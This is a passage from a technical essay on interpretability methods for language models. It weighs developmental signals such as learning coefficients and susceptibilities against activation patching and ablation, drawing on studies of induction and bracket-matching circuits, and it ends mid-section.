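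There are also propositions that researchers using either method must accept or reject. One is "On these texts, the curvature of K is zero for every small change to this head's weights." A researcher who measures the curvature in every direction and finds none must accept it. Suppose a second researcher leaves the weights alone, scales the head's output by 1 + g, and finds that K/g² approaches 0.5 as g shrinks, as it does for component A. She must reject the proposition, because scaling the output is the same as multiplying the head's output weights by 1 + g, and K/g² = 0.5 means a curvature of 1.

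The equivalence between changing weights and changing outputs is exact, and Ji and colleagues and Khemais both prove versions of it. A head's output weights act on values that the network has already computed, so changing the weights or changing the output passes the same numbers downstream. When Ji and colleagues tested this, the two methods gave identical results for an MLP and differed by about 0.00002 in log probability for a head, because the computer added the numbers in a different order. The equivalence is guaranteed only for patches that a single change of weights could produce on all the texts at once. Replacing an activation with its value from another text may not meet that condition.

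The ground truth for this proposition is easy to establish, since anyone with the weights can recompute both numbers and find the mistake. The imagined dispute about heads 3, 6 and 7 is harder to resolve. Either side could avoid it by redefining "belongs to the induction circuit" as "scores highly on my measurement", but that side would no longer be claiming anything about how the model continues a repeated sequence. If both sides keep making that claim, they contradict each other, and no agreed calculation would settle the dispute.

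## Where the two have been compared

Three papers each report both developmental signals and causal interventions for one trained network. The papers by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues use the same two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, whose heads researchers already understand fairly well. Ji and colleagues used Pythia-1B and describe their work as the first test of this kind in a pretrained language model. None of the papers contains a true conflict like the imagined one about heads 3, 6 and 7, but they contain several smaller disagreements, which the researchers often tried to explain with further interventions.

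### Token by token, almost no correlation

Baker and colleagues compared a head's per-token susceptibility with its ablation effect, the rise in the loss on that token when they replaced the head's output with zeros. They plotted the two measures for heads 0:0 and 1:2 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) on GitHub code and on a collection of mathematics problems. They call the correlation negligible in all four combinations. They also show one passage from a legal text, coloured by each measure for head 1:4. Repeated sequences stand out in the susceptibilities but not in the ablation effects.

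These three heads are a narrow choice, because Wang, Hoogland and colleagues classify all of them as multigram heads, which store multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps). The plots don't include an induction head, such as head 1:6, for which both measurements should respond to repeated sequences.

There is also a statistical reason to expect a low correlation. The first principal component of the susceptibilities, the response that all heads share, accounts for 99.14% of the variance in the second layer. That leaves 0.86% for everything that distinguishes one head from another. Suppose that this small remainder matched a head's ablation effects perfectly, and that the shared part was unrelated to them. The correlation between the full susceptibility and the ablation effect would then have a size of only

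√0.0086 ≈ 0.09.

In the first layer, where the shared part accounts for 95.34%, the same calculation gives √0.0466 ≈ 0.22. So a plot for head 1:2 could show no visible trend even if the informative part of its susceptibilities agreed completely with ablation. The result for head 0:0 is a little more informative, since a correlation of 0.22 should be visible with thousands of tokens. A fairer test would first subtract each token's average over heads, as Gordon and colleagues did before they looked for clusters, and then compute the correlation.

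Noise lowers the correlation further. The agreement between per-token averages and whole-dataset susceptibilities doesn't show how noisy a single token's value is, because averaging over about 160,000 tokens cancels most of the noise.

### Head by head, good agreement

The second principal component of the susceptibilities separates the induction circuit (positive weights) from the other heads (negative weights). It accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so the separation might be a coincidence.

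Baker and colleagues have two answers to that suspicion. They repeated the analysis with ten different samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset, and the weights varied little. They also trained three more models from different random seeds. The induction circuit ends up in different heads each time, and they report that the second component picked it out in all four models:

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
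|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

(A current-token head attends almost entirely to the token at its own position. Its role is less clear than that of the others.)

This is unlikely to be luck. There are 28 ways to choose two heads out of eight and 8 ways to choose one. If the component always singled out the right number of heads in the second layer, but chance determined which ones, all four second layers would come out right about once in 28 × 8 × 8 × 28 ≈ 50,000 attempts.

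However, the labels in the table rest only partly on causal evidence. The induction and previous-token labels came from attention scores, which measure how strongly a head attends to the position expected for its type, and ablation then supported them. The third principal component allows a more direct comparison with interventions. Ablation had identified heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 as involved in matching brackets, and all three are among the five heads with positive weights. But this component accounts for only 0.73% and 0.11% of the variance, and Baker and colleagues find the match less clear than for induction.

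### Learning coefficients that fit the ablation labels

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had earlier used ablation to label the heads of this model. For each head, they replaced the output with its average and collected, from 100,000 training samples, the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then sorted these tokens into induction patterns, bracket-like patterns and multigrams, and the researchers checked the results by hand. For head 1:5, the program classed 98% of the tokens as bracket-like.

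They also tracked each head's learning coefficient over training and grouped the curves with a clustering algorithm. The groups matched the labels, so a developmental signal and a causal one agreed. This is not a demanding test, though, because each layer has only eight curves. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, and the standard measures of clustering quality did not work well on so few curves. Groups fitted to one model mostly carried over to three others, with a few mistakes, such as a previous-token head that was grouped with the current-token heads.

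The timing of the two induction heads is stronger evidence. When Wang, Hoogland and colleagues computed the coefficients on code, the coefficient for head 1:6 peaked several thousand training steps after the one for head 1:7. They checked this by ablating one induction head at each checkpoint and measuring how much the model still gained from a longer context. The remaining gain had to come mostly from the other head. With 1:7 ablated, the gain appeared when the coefficient for 1:6 peaked, and the same held with the heads swapped.

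### A surprise in the first layer

The disagreement arose when they computed the coefficients against a one-layer model's predictions instead of the actual next tokens. A one-layer model can predict simple multigrams, but nothing that requires combining heads from two layers. This version of the coefficient therefore measures how much information a head's weights hold about simple multigrams.

Early in training it follows the ordinary coefficient, but it begins to fall behind around the time previous-token heads form. The gap is largest in a group that includes the previous-token, current-token and induction heads. This makes sense, since these heads help with simple multigrams early and later take on other functions. But the group also includes the first-layer multigram heads, which surprised Wang, Hoogland and colleagues because their ablations indicated that those heads work mainly on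 multigrams throughout training.

The researchers suspected that the label "multigram" covered two different jobs. They thought the first-layer heads might stop storing simple multigrams and begin to support second-layer heads that predict more complex ones, such as nested brackets. To test this, they first repeated the ablation analysis at step 8,500 and compared it with the end of training, at step 50,000. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helps to complete words like "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end, those words are no longer among the tokens most affected by its removal, and removing it affects many of the same brackets as removing head 1:5. Head 0:0 changes similarly. It first helps to predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago", but head 1:0 later takes this over, and 0:0 keeps only the "ago" that completes words like "Santiago".

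Then they tested the connection between the layers with path patching, which changes a component's effect along one route only:

1. Replace the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, and save the output that head 1:5 produces as a result.
2. Run the model normally, but put the saved output in place of 1:5's own.

In the second run, the first-layer heads still do everything else they normally do, so any rise in the loss comes from 1:5 losing its input from them. On artificial sentences with nested parentheses, the loss rose, starting at the point in training where the coefficients had suggested a change of role. On sentences without nesting, the effect was temporary and was small by the end of training.

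Their third piece of evidence is the composition score, which is computed from the weights alone and measures how much of an earlier head's output a later head is set up to read. For all the first-layer multigram heads, the scores with second-layer multigram heads fall early in training, then rise together while the induction heads form.

If this account is right, neither of the original measurements was wrong. The first-layer heads lost information about simple multigrams, and ablating them still damaged multigrams, but different ones. The learning coefficient gave the researchers a reason to investigate that the ablation labels could not, because the labels stayed the same when the heads' function changed. But the researchers accepted the explanation because of ablation and path patching, with the weights as additional support. This evidence does not fully establish the circuit they propose,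 which includes the multigram heads of both layers. The path-patching result concerns only one second-layer head and one kind of sentence. The composition scores cover all the multigram heads, but a high score only means that one head could use another's output.

In a smaller disagreement, about head 0:0, each method was right about a different period of training. The head's ablation scores set it apart from the other first-layer multigram heads for most of training, but its learning coefficient follows a curve similar to theirs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used a token-by-token analysis, which combines ablation with attention patterns, to study the head at both stages. They found that at step 8,500 it was unusual, as the ablation scores suggest, because it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text. By the end of training it was an ordinary multigram head, which is consistent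 with its learning coefficient.

They also compared replacing a head's output with zero, with its average, and with its output on another randomly chosen text. The curves over training mostly have the same shape. Head 1:3 is an exception, with a peak that appears only when the replacement is zero. At the end of training, replacement from another text ranks the heads in nearly the same order as the learning coefficients do.

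### A larger model with a circuit fixed by interventions

Ji and colleagues instead began by establishing a circuit for closing brackets in Pythia-1B, using standard interpretability methods and no learning coefficients. They then asked whether the geometry of the loss agreed with the causal effects. They measured all 144 of the model's components (16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP) at 154 checkpoints.

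To find the circuit, they ablated each component in turn. They also started from a heavily ablated model and restored components one by one until it regained 80% of the original gap between the scores of right and wrong brackets. They then used path patching and other tests to assign roles to 26 components. As a check, they took the components that write information about which brackets are still open and removed the directions that encode it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

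That is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but the model has only partly learned the task. It predicts the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions, and 77% of its errors are opening brackets, which the rules usually also allow there.

### Fisher trace and gain Fisher

Ji and colleagues measure the curvature of K, the change in the model's predictions, in two ways. The Fisher trace is half the sum of the curvatures over all directions in which a component's weights can move. If the curvatures in two directions are 9 and 1, the Fisher trace is 5, and a random move of size r raises K by about 5r² on average. Gain Fisher is the curvature in the direction that scales the component's whole output by 1 + g. The column "Curvature at g = 0" in the earlier table lists it for components A, B and C.

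The estimated learning coefficient is related to these curvatures. When K is a simple parabola in every direction, with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ),

where s = nβ/γ compares the sampler's penalty on high loss with its pull toward the trained weights. For small s, this is just s times the Fisher trace. With curvatures 9 and 1 and s = 0.001, it is about 0.005. For large s, every direction with noticeable curvature contributes nearly ½, so the estimate counts directions instead of adding up their steepness. At s = 1,000, the same two directions give 0.999. Doubling both curvatures would double the estimate at s = 0.001 and leave it almost unchanged at s = 1,000.

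### Agreement, much of it shared by the whole model

At the final checkpoint, the learning-coefficient estimates and ablation with zeros ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit only on artificial strings, so there was no established circuit for natural text to judge either ranking against.

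They tested whether a component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect change at the same times during training. They correlated the changes between neighbouring checkpoints after removing what the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step could explain. The median correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. The median correlation between the values themselves was much lower, at 0.15.

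They then checked how much of the 0.51 was about the individual component, by pairing each component's curve with the median ablation curve of the whole model:

| Quantity | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the model's median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of directions (large s) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

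All values in the table refer to changes between checkpoints. A component's Fisher trace follows the typical component's ablation effect almost as well as it follows its own. Some of the agreement is specific to the component, since pairing each component with another at random gives only 0.26. But the Fisher trace is little help in identifying which component is acquiring a role at a given time.

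One reason is that much of the change in a component's curve comes from changes in other parts of the network. Ji and colleagues swapped weights between checkpoints to divide each change in the Fisher trace among its causes. The component's own weights accounted for 21%, later parts of the network for 44% and earlier parts for 35%. A rise in a head's curve can therefore mean that another part of the network has started to use the head's output.

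The count of directions is more specific to each component, but it correlates only weakly with ablation effects inside the circuit, where it would be most useful. The correlation is 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit and 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components become more important by growing stronger in directions that the data already constrain. This barely changes the count, as in the example with doubled curvatures.

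Gain Fisher agrees best with ablation by far, but it is nearly an intervention itself. It measures the effect of scaling a component's output by a tiny amount, while zero ablation scales the same output to zero. A correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that the effects of small and large versions of one intervention change together on this task, which is useful to know because components like B and C in the earlier table would break the relation. It does not show that a different kind of developmental signal independently identified the same components. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to the ablation effect (0.07 for changes).

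### Eight heads that can stand in for one another

The eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B show a limit shared by geometry and ablation. Removing all eight together does far more damage than the sum of the separate removals, as expected if the heads can partly compensate for each other. When Ji and colleagues summed the heads' Fisher traces, changes in that sum tracked changes in the summed effects of single ablations (0.71) but not changes in the effect of the joint ablation (0.03).

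An example from their appendix shows how this can happen. Two components with strengths a and b produce the output

f = a + b − ab,

and training has set both strengths to 1, so f = 1. Setting a to zero leaves f = b = 1, and setting b to zero leaves f = a = 1. Setting both to zero gives f = 0. Ablating one component at a time shows no effect, and the curvature for each component alone is zero as well, because f stays at 1 however far a single strength moves. Both methods would class the components as irrelevant, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

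Single-component geometry and single ablations can therefore agree even when both miss redundancy. For 43 pairs of components from the circuit, Ji and colleagues computed how much changing one component alters the network's response to the other, and compared this with the part of the joint ablation effect that single ablations don't explain. The correlation was about 0.15, against 0.05 for pairs outside the circuit, so the geometry of pairs contains some information about these interactions, but not much.

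### Draws that leave the region

For these results, Ji and colleagues drew random weight changes of a chosen typical size instead of using the ordinary SGLD sampler, because they had found that that sampler's draws leave the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. They defined this region by several conditions, including that K is at most 0.02 and the loss changes by at most 0.1. All draws stayed inside the region in 99.96% of measurements when the weight changes were 2.5% of a weight's typical magnitude, and in 52% when they were 20%.

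They also found that when the draws go too far, the SGLD estimates have almost no relation to the Fisher trace or gain Fisher. The estimates do follow the quartic coefficient (0.50), which measures how much faster or slower than a parabola K rises. Component B in the earlier table has a purely quartic curve. But the quartic coefficients of different components rise and fall nearly together over training, so they give little information about any one component's role, and their relation to ablation effects was slightly negative.

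This casts some doubt on the small-model results, which rely on SGLD, but it doesn't refute them. Baker and colleagues set the strength of the pull toward the trained weights to γ = 300, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues set it to 200. With that pull alone, each weight would spread around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.058 and 0.071 respectively. Whether that is small depends on the size of the trained weights. The samplers' results in the small model match the known heads across several seeds, which would be odd if the draws contained only noise. They could still match if the draws went beyond the local region, since a larger disturbance of the weights can also help show what a head does, but the theory of learning coefficients would then no longer explain why the method works.

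### Which kinds of disagreement these are

The disagreements fall into the kinds distinguished in the previous section, and most of them suggest a next experiment.

| Result | Kind of disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities and ablation effects are unrelated token by token | Different quantities, perhaps with sampling error | Remove the response shared by all heads, repeat the chains, include induction heads |
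| First-layer heads lose information about simple multigrams, but ablating them still damages multigrams | Different inputs | Separate simple from complex multigrams, as the researchers did |
| Head 1:3 has an ablation peak only with zeros | Probably an effect of the intervention | Compare further replacement values |
| Agreement falls from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text | Different quantities, which matter more on these inputs | Identify the circuit on natural text, and compare along the direction of the ablation |
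| Summed Fisher traces do not follow joint ablation | Different quantities | Measure both methods on the same group of heads |
| SGLD estimates are unrelated to local curvature | Sampling error | Restrict the draws to the region |

The absence of a true conflict is weaker evidence for either method than it looks, because two of the three studies had little chance of finding one. Ji and colleagues never used geometry to produce a competing list of circuit members, so geometry could correlate poorly with the circuit but could not contradict it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used ablation both to label the heads and to judge the surprising case. The susceptibility analysis by Baker and colleagues came closest to a real test, since its second component divided the heads in a way that could have contradicted the earlier labels but did not.

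None of the three studies compares per-token susceptibilities with activation patching on the same inputs in a large model. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation, in a model of 3 million parameters. The other two studies used learning coefficients, which give one value per component and dataset rather than one per token. Cost is not an obvious obstacle, since Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 384 heads of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters for about $2,000 per checkpoint. A direct comparison could use texts with a repeated sequence. For each head, researchers would compute the susceptibility of the token that completes the repetition, subtract the average over heads, and then patch in that head's output from a text without the earlier occurrence. If the two methods identified different heads, and still did with new sampling chains, new texts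 and smaller patches, researchers would have found a true conflict in a model that was not designed to contain one.

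## The argument for patching as the standard

Suppose researchers run that comparison on repeated sequences and the two methods do identify different heads. Someone who takes patching as the standard would keep the patching result, and the argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. A claim about a mechanism is a claim about causes. "This head copies the token that followed the earlier match" means that the head's output makes the model predict that token.
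2. The way to test a causal claim is to intervene, which means changing the supposed cause, leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the effect changes.
3. Patching is an intervention on the variable that the claim names, here the head's output.
4. So when patching and a developmental signal support contradictory claims about a mechanism, we should accept the patching result.

The first premise is hard to dispute if an explanation has to trace a causal chain from a component to a behaviour, as the definition in *Evaluating Explanations* requires.

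The second premise is also plausible, but it favours patching less than it seems to. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that the methods interpretability studies call causal are typically counterfactual interventions such as patching. But learning coefficients and susceptibilities also come from deliberate changes, because the sampler moves a component's weights and records the effect on the loss. Among the developmental signals discussed here, only per-token loss curves are purely observational. Patching adds control, because the researcher chooses the exact value and input, while the sampler's changes are largely random. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

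### Support from causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, credits the theory of causality with giving interpretability a mathematically precise framework. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger and colleagues, connects that framework to patching and proposes to use "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. For induction, an interchange intervention could go like this:

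1. Write the hypothesis as a small program. A variable V holds the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and the program outputs V.
2. Match V to a part of the network, such as one head's output at the final position.
3. Take two texts. In the Dursley text V is "urs". In a text about a Mr Dunstan it is "uns", if the name splits that way.
4. Run the program on the Dursley text, but set V to its value from the Dunstan text. The program outputs "uns".
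5. Do the same in the network, by patching in the head's output from the Dunstan text. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now predict "uns".

This test is more demanding than checking whether a prediction gets worse. Removing a head could hurt the prediction for many reasons, but a switch to "uns" is hard to explain unless the patched activation carries information about which token to copy. We can't derive a prediction that specific from a learning coefficient or a susceptibility.

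In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran interchange interventions on five Pythia models doing a task of this kind. They replaced the whole shared state at the final position with the state from a text that had a different answer. In the four models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the other text's answer at least 94% of the time. The same swap in the first three layers never had this effect. The test can therefore fail, as a good test should, but swapping the whole state shows only that the answer is present at that point, not which head put it there.

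Patching also lets researchers test separately whether a head is necessary and whether it is sufficient, instead of asking only whether it matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues take this distinction from a 2024 guide to patching by Heimersheim and Nanda. *Noising* tests whether a component is necessary by putting its value from a corrupted text into a run on the original text. *Denoising* tests whether it is sufficient by putting its original value into a run on the corrupted text.

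### What "operational" adds

So far, the argument treats patching only as the best evidence about the mechanism. Even the best evidence can be wrong, and a strong developmental signal could sometimes outweigh a weak patching result. To rule that out, proponents of patching must adopt an operational standard, in which the measuring procedure defines what it measures. A component's role is then defined as its effect under the accepted patch, so a patching result can be wrong only if the experiment was carried out incorrectly.

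Bayat Makou and colleagues define "circuit" operationally, as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they say they deliberately made the definition depend on the method. They do not infer that patching overrules other kinds of evidence, and their results are a reason to avoid drawing strong conclusions from any one circuit.

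An operational standard settles disputes only if researchers accept one procedure. If they patch in several ways and get different results, the standard assigns several roles to the same component. This problem is easiest to see in the choice of replacement value.

### A head that writes 4 or 6

A hypothetical head writes 4 or 6, equally often, to signal which of two cases the text falls under. Later layers subtract 5, so in normal operation they read −1 or +1.

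| Replacement value | Later layers read | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | What happens if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean over many texts (5) | 0 | What happens if the signal no longer distinguishes the two cases? |
| Value from a text of the other kind | +1 instead of −1, or −1 instead of +1 | What happens if the head signals the other case? |

Zero ablation gives later layers a reading five times larger than any they normally get. Mean ablation removes the distinction, but it gives a reading of 0, which also never occurs in normal operation. Only patching in the value from another text keeps the reading in its normal range. The researcher has to choose that text carefully, because a text picked at random has the same value half the time, and then the patch changes nothing.

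The mean also depends on which texts are averaged. If nine texts in ten had the value 4, the mean would be 4.2 and later layers would read −0.8. Mean-ablation would then barely change anything on a text with the value 4.

These differences can change the answer to an ordinary research question. Suppose that the two cases make no difference to the model's task, but that the model works badly when later layers read extreme values, and that the score of the right answer falls by however much the absolute value of the reading exceeds 1. Zero-ablation lowers the score by 4, but replacing the head's output with its mean or its value from another text doesn't lower it at all. Whether the head "contributes to the task" then depends on whether keeping later layers in their working range counts as a contribution. All three replacements are interventions on the head's output, so the third premise is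 true of each and gives no reason to prefer one.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Researchers have known about this problem for some time. In 2024 Zhang and Nanda published a study of metrics and methods for activation patching, and Li and Janson proposed optal ablation, which replaces an activation with whatever constant keeps the model's loss lowest. This measures something different again, which is how well the model could do without the component's information if the replacement itself did as little harm as possible. Li and Subramani (2026) cite both works in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and add that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

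The choice can even determine which of two circuits looks better. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with "Frodo". They compared a circuit of 26 heads in the small language model GPT-2 Small, which earlier researchers had found by hand, with circuits from automated searches. One search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between components and drops each one whose patching changes the output by less than a set threshold. To score a circuit, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations outside it and computed

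F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty),

where m is the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, and "empty" means that nothing is left intact. F = 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole gap.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Hand-found circuit | ACDC circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 1.167 |
| Value from another text | 0.644 | 0.887 |
| Optimised constant | 0.906 | 0.869 |

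Which circuit is more faithful depends on the replacement values. The hand-found circuit scores closer to 1 with the mean or the optimised constant, while the ACDC circuit scores closer to 1 with values from another text.

A circuit can also score well despite a serious omission. With mean-ablation, the hand-found circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those that it got wrong. Whatever causes most of the errors therefore lies outside the circuit. Zhang and colleagues found part of the cause by restoring omitted heads at selected positions, which raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. This supports patching, since more interventions exposed what the first ones had missed, although someone first had to think of examining the errors.

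Changing the replacement value can make a single head's effect disappear. In an informal experiment from 2026, an independent researcher looked for the head that drives one feature of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters. The feature, a pattern in the shared state, was active on repeated phrases. Zero-ablating one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The experiment covered one model and one layer, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

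Even when the replacement value is fixed, the damage from an ablation may have little to do with what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. For each mean-ablation, they made a control by applying a change of the same size at the same place, with its entries shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablations and the controls did almost the same damage on average, with a difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, some real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, so the test can detect lost content. Single ablations in MambaVision do little damage to begin with, and language models may behave differently. Still, the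 control is easy to add, and a patching standard could reasonably require it.

Other findings hold up well when the replacement changes. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

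The circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to their tasks. With the first of the two scoring methods, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's own selection. However, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With the second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

These results came from zero-ablation. With mean-ablation, the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points, and the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. The results may be stable across methods because Li and Subramani ablated tens of components at once and measured accuracy on a whole task, so the peculiarities of any one head had less effect.

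The lack of specificity also raises a different problem for the operational definition. If every task needs a component, patching it has a large effect on each task, so by this definition the component has a large role in both addition and science questions. That may be correct, but it does not explain how the model adds.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

An operational definition should at least give the same circuit when researchers repeat the procedure. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task close to the induction example. The model reads five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data, used each band as a condition, and added a fifth, mixed condition. For each condition, they drew three sets of texts and ran ACDC on each set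 in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only 21 to 27% of the connections recurred in all three circuits for the same condition. Yet across the models, each circuit's accuracy on texts from another draw was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own draw. The circuits also passed the usual test of necessity, since ablating them reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

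Two different circuits can both pass the patching tests. Suppose the behaviour needs a component K and either of two routes, P or Q. A search that tests P first drops it, because removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep Q. A search that tests Q first ends up with P. K and Q together are sufficient for the behaviour, and removing both breaks it because P is useless without K. The same is true of K and P. Both circuits therefore pass, but neither describes the intact model, which has both routes.

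The heads found by the search vary much less across conditions than the connections do. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction appeared in every condition. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The search procedure can therefore support the claim that these heads perform induction far better than the claim that an exact set of connections does.

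Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the connections found for only one frequency band serve that band specifically. They added these connections to the shared core and measured the gain in accuracy. With replacement values from another text, accuracy in the largest model rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band itself and 73.3 on the others, so the benefit was almost entirely general. They repeated the test using zeros and means as replacement values, and conclude that the band's small advantage is a product of the replacement method.

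The general benefit persists when means replace zeros, but their explanation of the remainder is less secure. With zeros, the three largest models performed so badly that the added connections improved them by less than half a point, which was too little for an advantage to show. With means, the estimated advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant.

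The circuit that patching finds also depends on the search algorithm. Li and Subramani used two fast methods that estimate patching effects from gradients, because actual patching takes a separate run for each component. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, less than the 56% shared by the first method's circuits for two different tasks. A defender of patching can fairly answer that real patches should decide between these approximations. But large studies often rely on such approximations, so many of the circuits one might use as a standard come from them.

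### Sufficient but not necessary

Khemais proves that patching can show that each of several components is sufficient for a decision when ablation shows that none is necessary. This happens in the earlier additive example, where two components each contributed 1 on text A and −0.5 on text B, and the decision followed the sign of their total.

Khemais attributes the disagreement between patching and ablation to redundancy. Either component can produce decision A by itself, so neither is needed for it. That is true, but a version with a single component shows that it is not the whole explanation. In this version, the component makes the same contributions as before and the rest of the network adds a constant −0.5, so the score on B is still −1.

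| Intervention on one component | Two components | One component |
|---|---|---|
| None, text A | 2 | 0.5 |
| None, text B | −1 | −1 |
| Text B, value from A | 0.5 (flips) | 0.5 (flips) |
| Text A, value from B | 0.5 (no flip) | −1 (flips) |
| Text B, zero | −0.5 (no flip) | −0.5 (no flip) |
| Text A, zero | 1 (no flip) | −0.5 (flips) |

The right-hand column has no redundancy. The component is the only difference between the two texts, and patching it flips the decision in both directions. Zero-ablating it on text B leaves the decision unchanged, which makes the component look unnecessary, but only because zero is on the same side of the threshold as −0.5. Redundancy appears in the row "Text A, value from B". With two components, patching one is enough to produce the decision in text B but not to undo it in text A. Patching in both directions is therefore a better test for redundancy than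 comparing patching with zero-ablation, because that comparison also depends on the replacement value.

Khemais reports a similar split in a small trained transformer. Patching one site shifted the output more than the text that supplied the patched value would have, but ablating that site left most answers correct.

If a component must be necessary to count as part of the mechanism, then neither component in the left-hand column counts, and the decision has no mechanism. If sufficiency is enough, both count. A developmental signal that picked out both would contradict the necessity version of the standard and agree with the sufficiency version, which clearly describes this case better.

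### The indexed-question reply

A defender of patching can reply that none of these results contradict one another. The earlier formula for an intervention's effect left out the replacement value, r. Written in full, it is

s(S, x, r, M) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x, with S set to r)).

Patching gives a true answer to a specific question once the researcher states the component, the inputs, the replacement value and the output measure. If a head writes either 4 or 6, setting its output to zero and setting it to 5 are different experiments, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree. Similarly, a drug can do better than a placebo but no better than an existing drug, and doctors can accept both results because the trials made different comparisons.

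This is a good reply to the objection that patching is inconsistent, and it suggests a useful rule for reporting. For example, the Gemma experiment shows that the feature depends on the head's output being nonzero, but gives no evidence that it depends on how that output varies between texts. Both findings are informative, but neither means the same as "this head drives the feature".

But the original argument concluded that patching should overrule other methods, which is harder to justify when the standard consists of many separate questions. Whether patching can overrule a developmental signal depends on what the signal is taken to show. Suppose that susceptibilities support the claim that heads 6 and 7 copy the repeated token and no other component does. This claim predicts that the model will lose most of its confidence in the token if a researcher patches both heads together with their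 outputs from a text without the earlier occurrence. If the model loses none, over many texts and with the measurement done properly, that is strong evidence against the claim, and no susceptibility value can outweigh it.

Patching only one of the two heads would be a much weaker test, because the other might do the job alone. Zero-ablating both would also be weaker, because the damage could come from losing a constant that later layers need. A researcher therefore has to work out which patch is relevant to the claim before patching can settle anything. For claims about what information a component carries, whole-state patching from a closely matched text, in both directions, is a sensible default. It suits these claims because they concern differences between inputs, a reason that does not come from patching itself.

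Some developmental claims don't imply any particular patching result. For example, "Small changes to this head's weights affect the loss on this token" can be true even if replacing the head's output has no effect, as with component C earlier. Patching results can't overrule such claims because they don't contradict them.

The strict operational version also has a problem with disagreements between the two methods. If a component's role is just its effect under a stated patch, a developmental signal that ranks components differently is measuring something else, so it doesn't conflict with the patching result. The two can conflict if "role" means something more, such as what the component does in the intact network, but then patching is again evidence about that role and can be wrong.

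The argument supports only a narrower rule, that a patching result should override a developmental signal when a claim based on the signal predicts the result of a specific patch and the prediction is wrong. Even this rule assumes that the patch acts through a route the network uses without intervention.

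## Whether a patch can create the effect it reports

A patch is most likely to work through a route the network doesn't normally use when researchers patch only part of an activation and let an optimiser choose the part.

They patch parts because one activation often carries several pieces of information. If a head writes both a name and the name's position, swapping its whole output doesn't show which of the two matters. Subspace patching swaps only the part that lies along a chosen direction v, a vector of length 1:

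h_patched = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v,

where h is the original activation and h′ is the activation from the other text. A common way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until the patched network gives the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

### A route that only the patch uses

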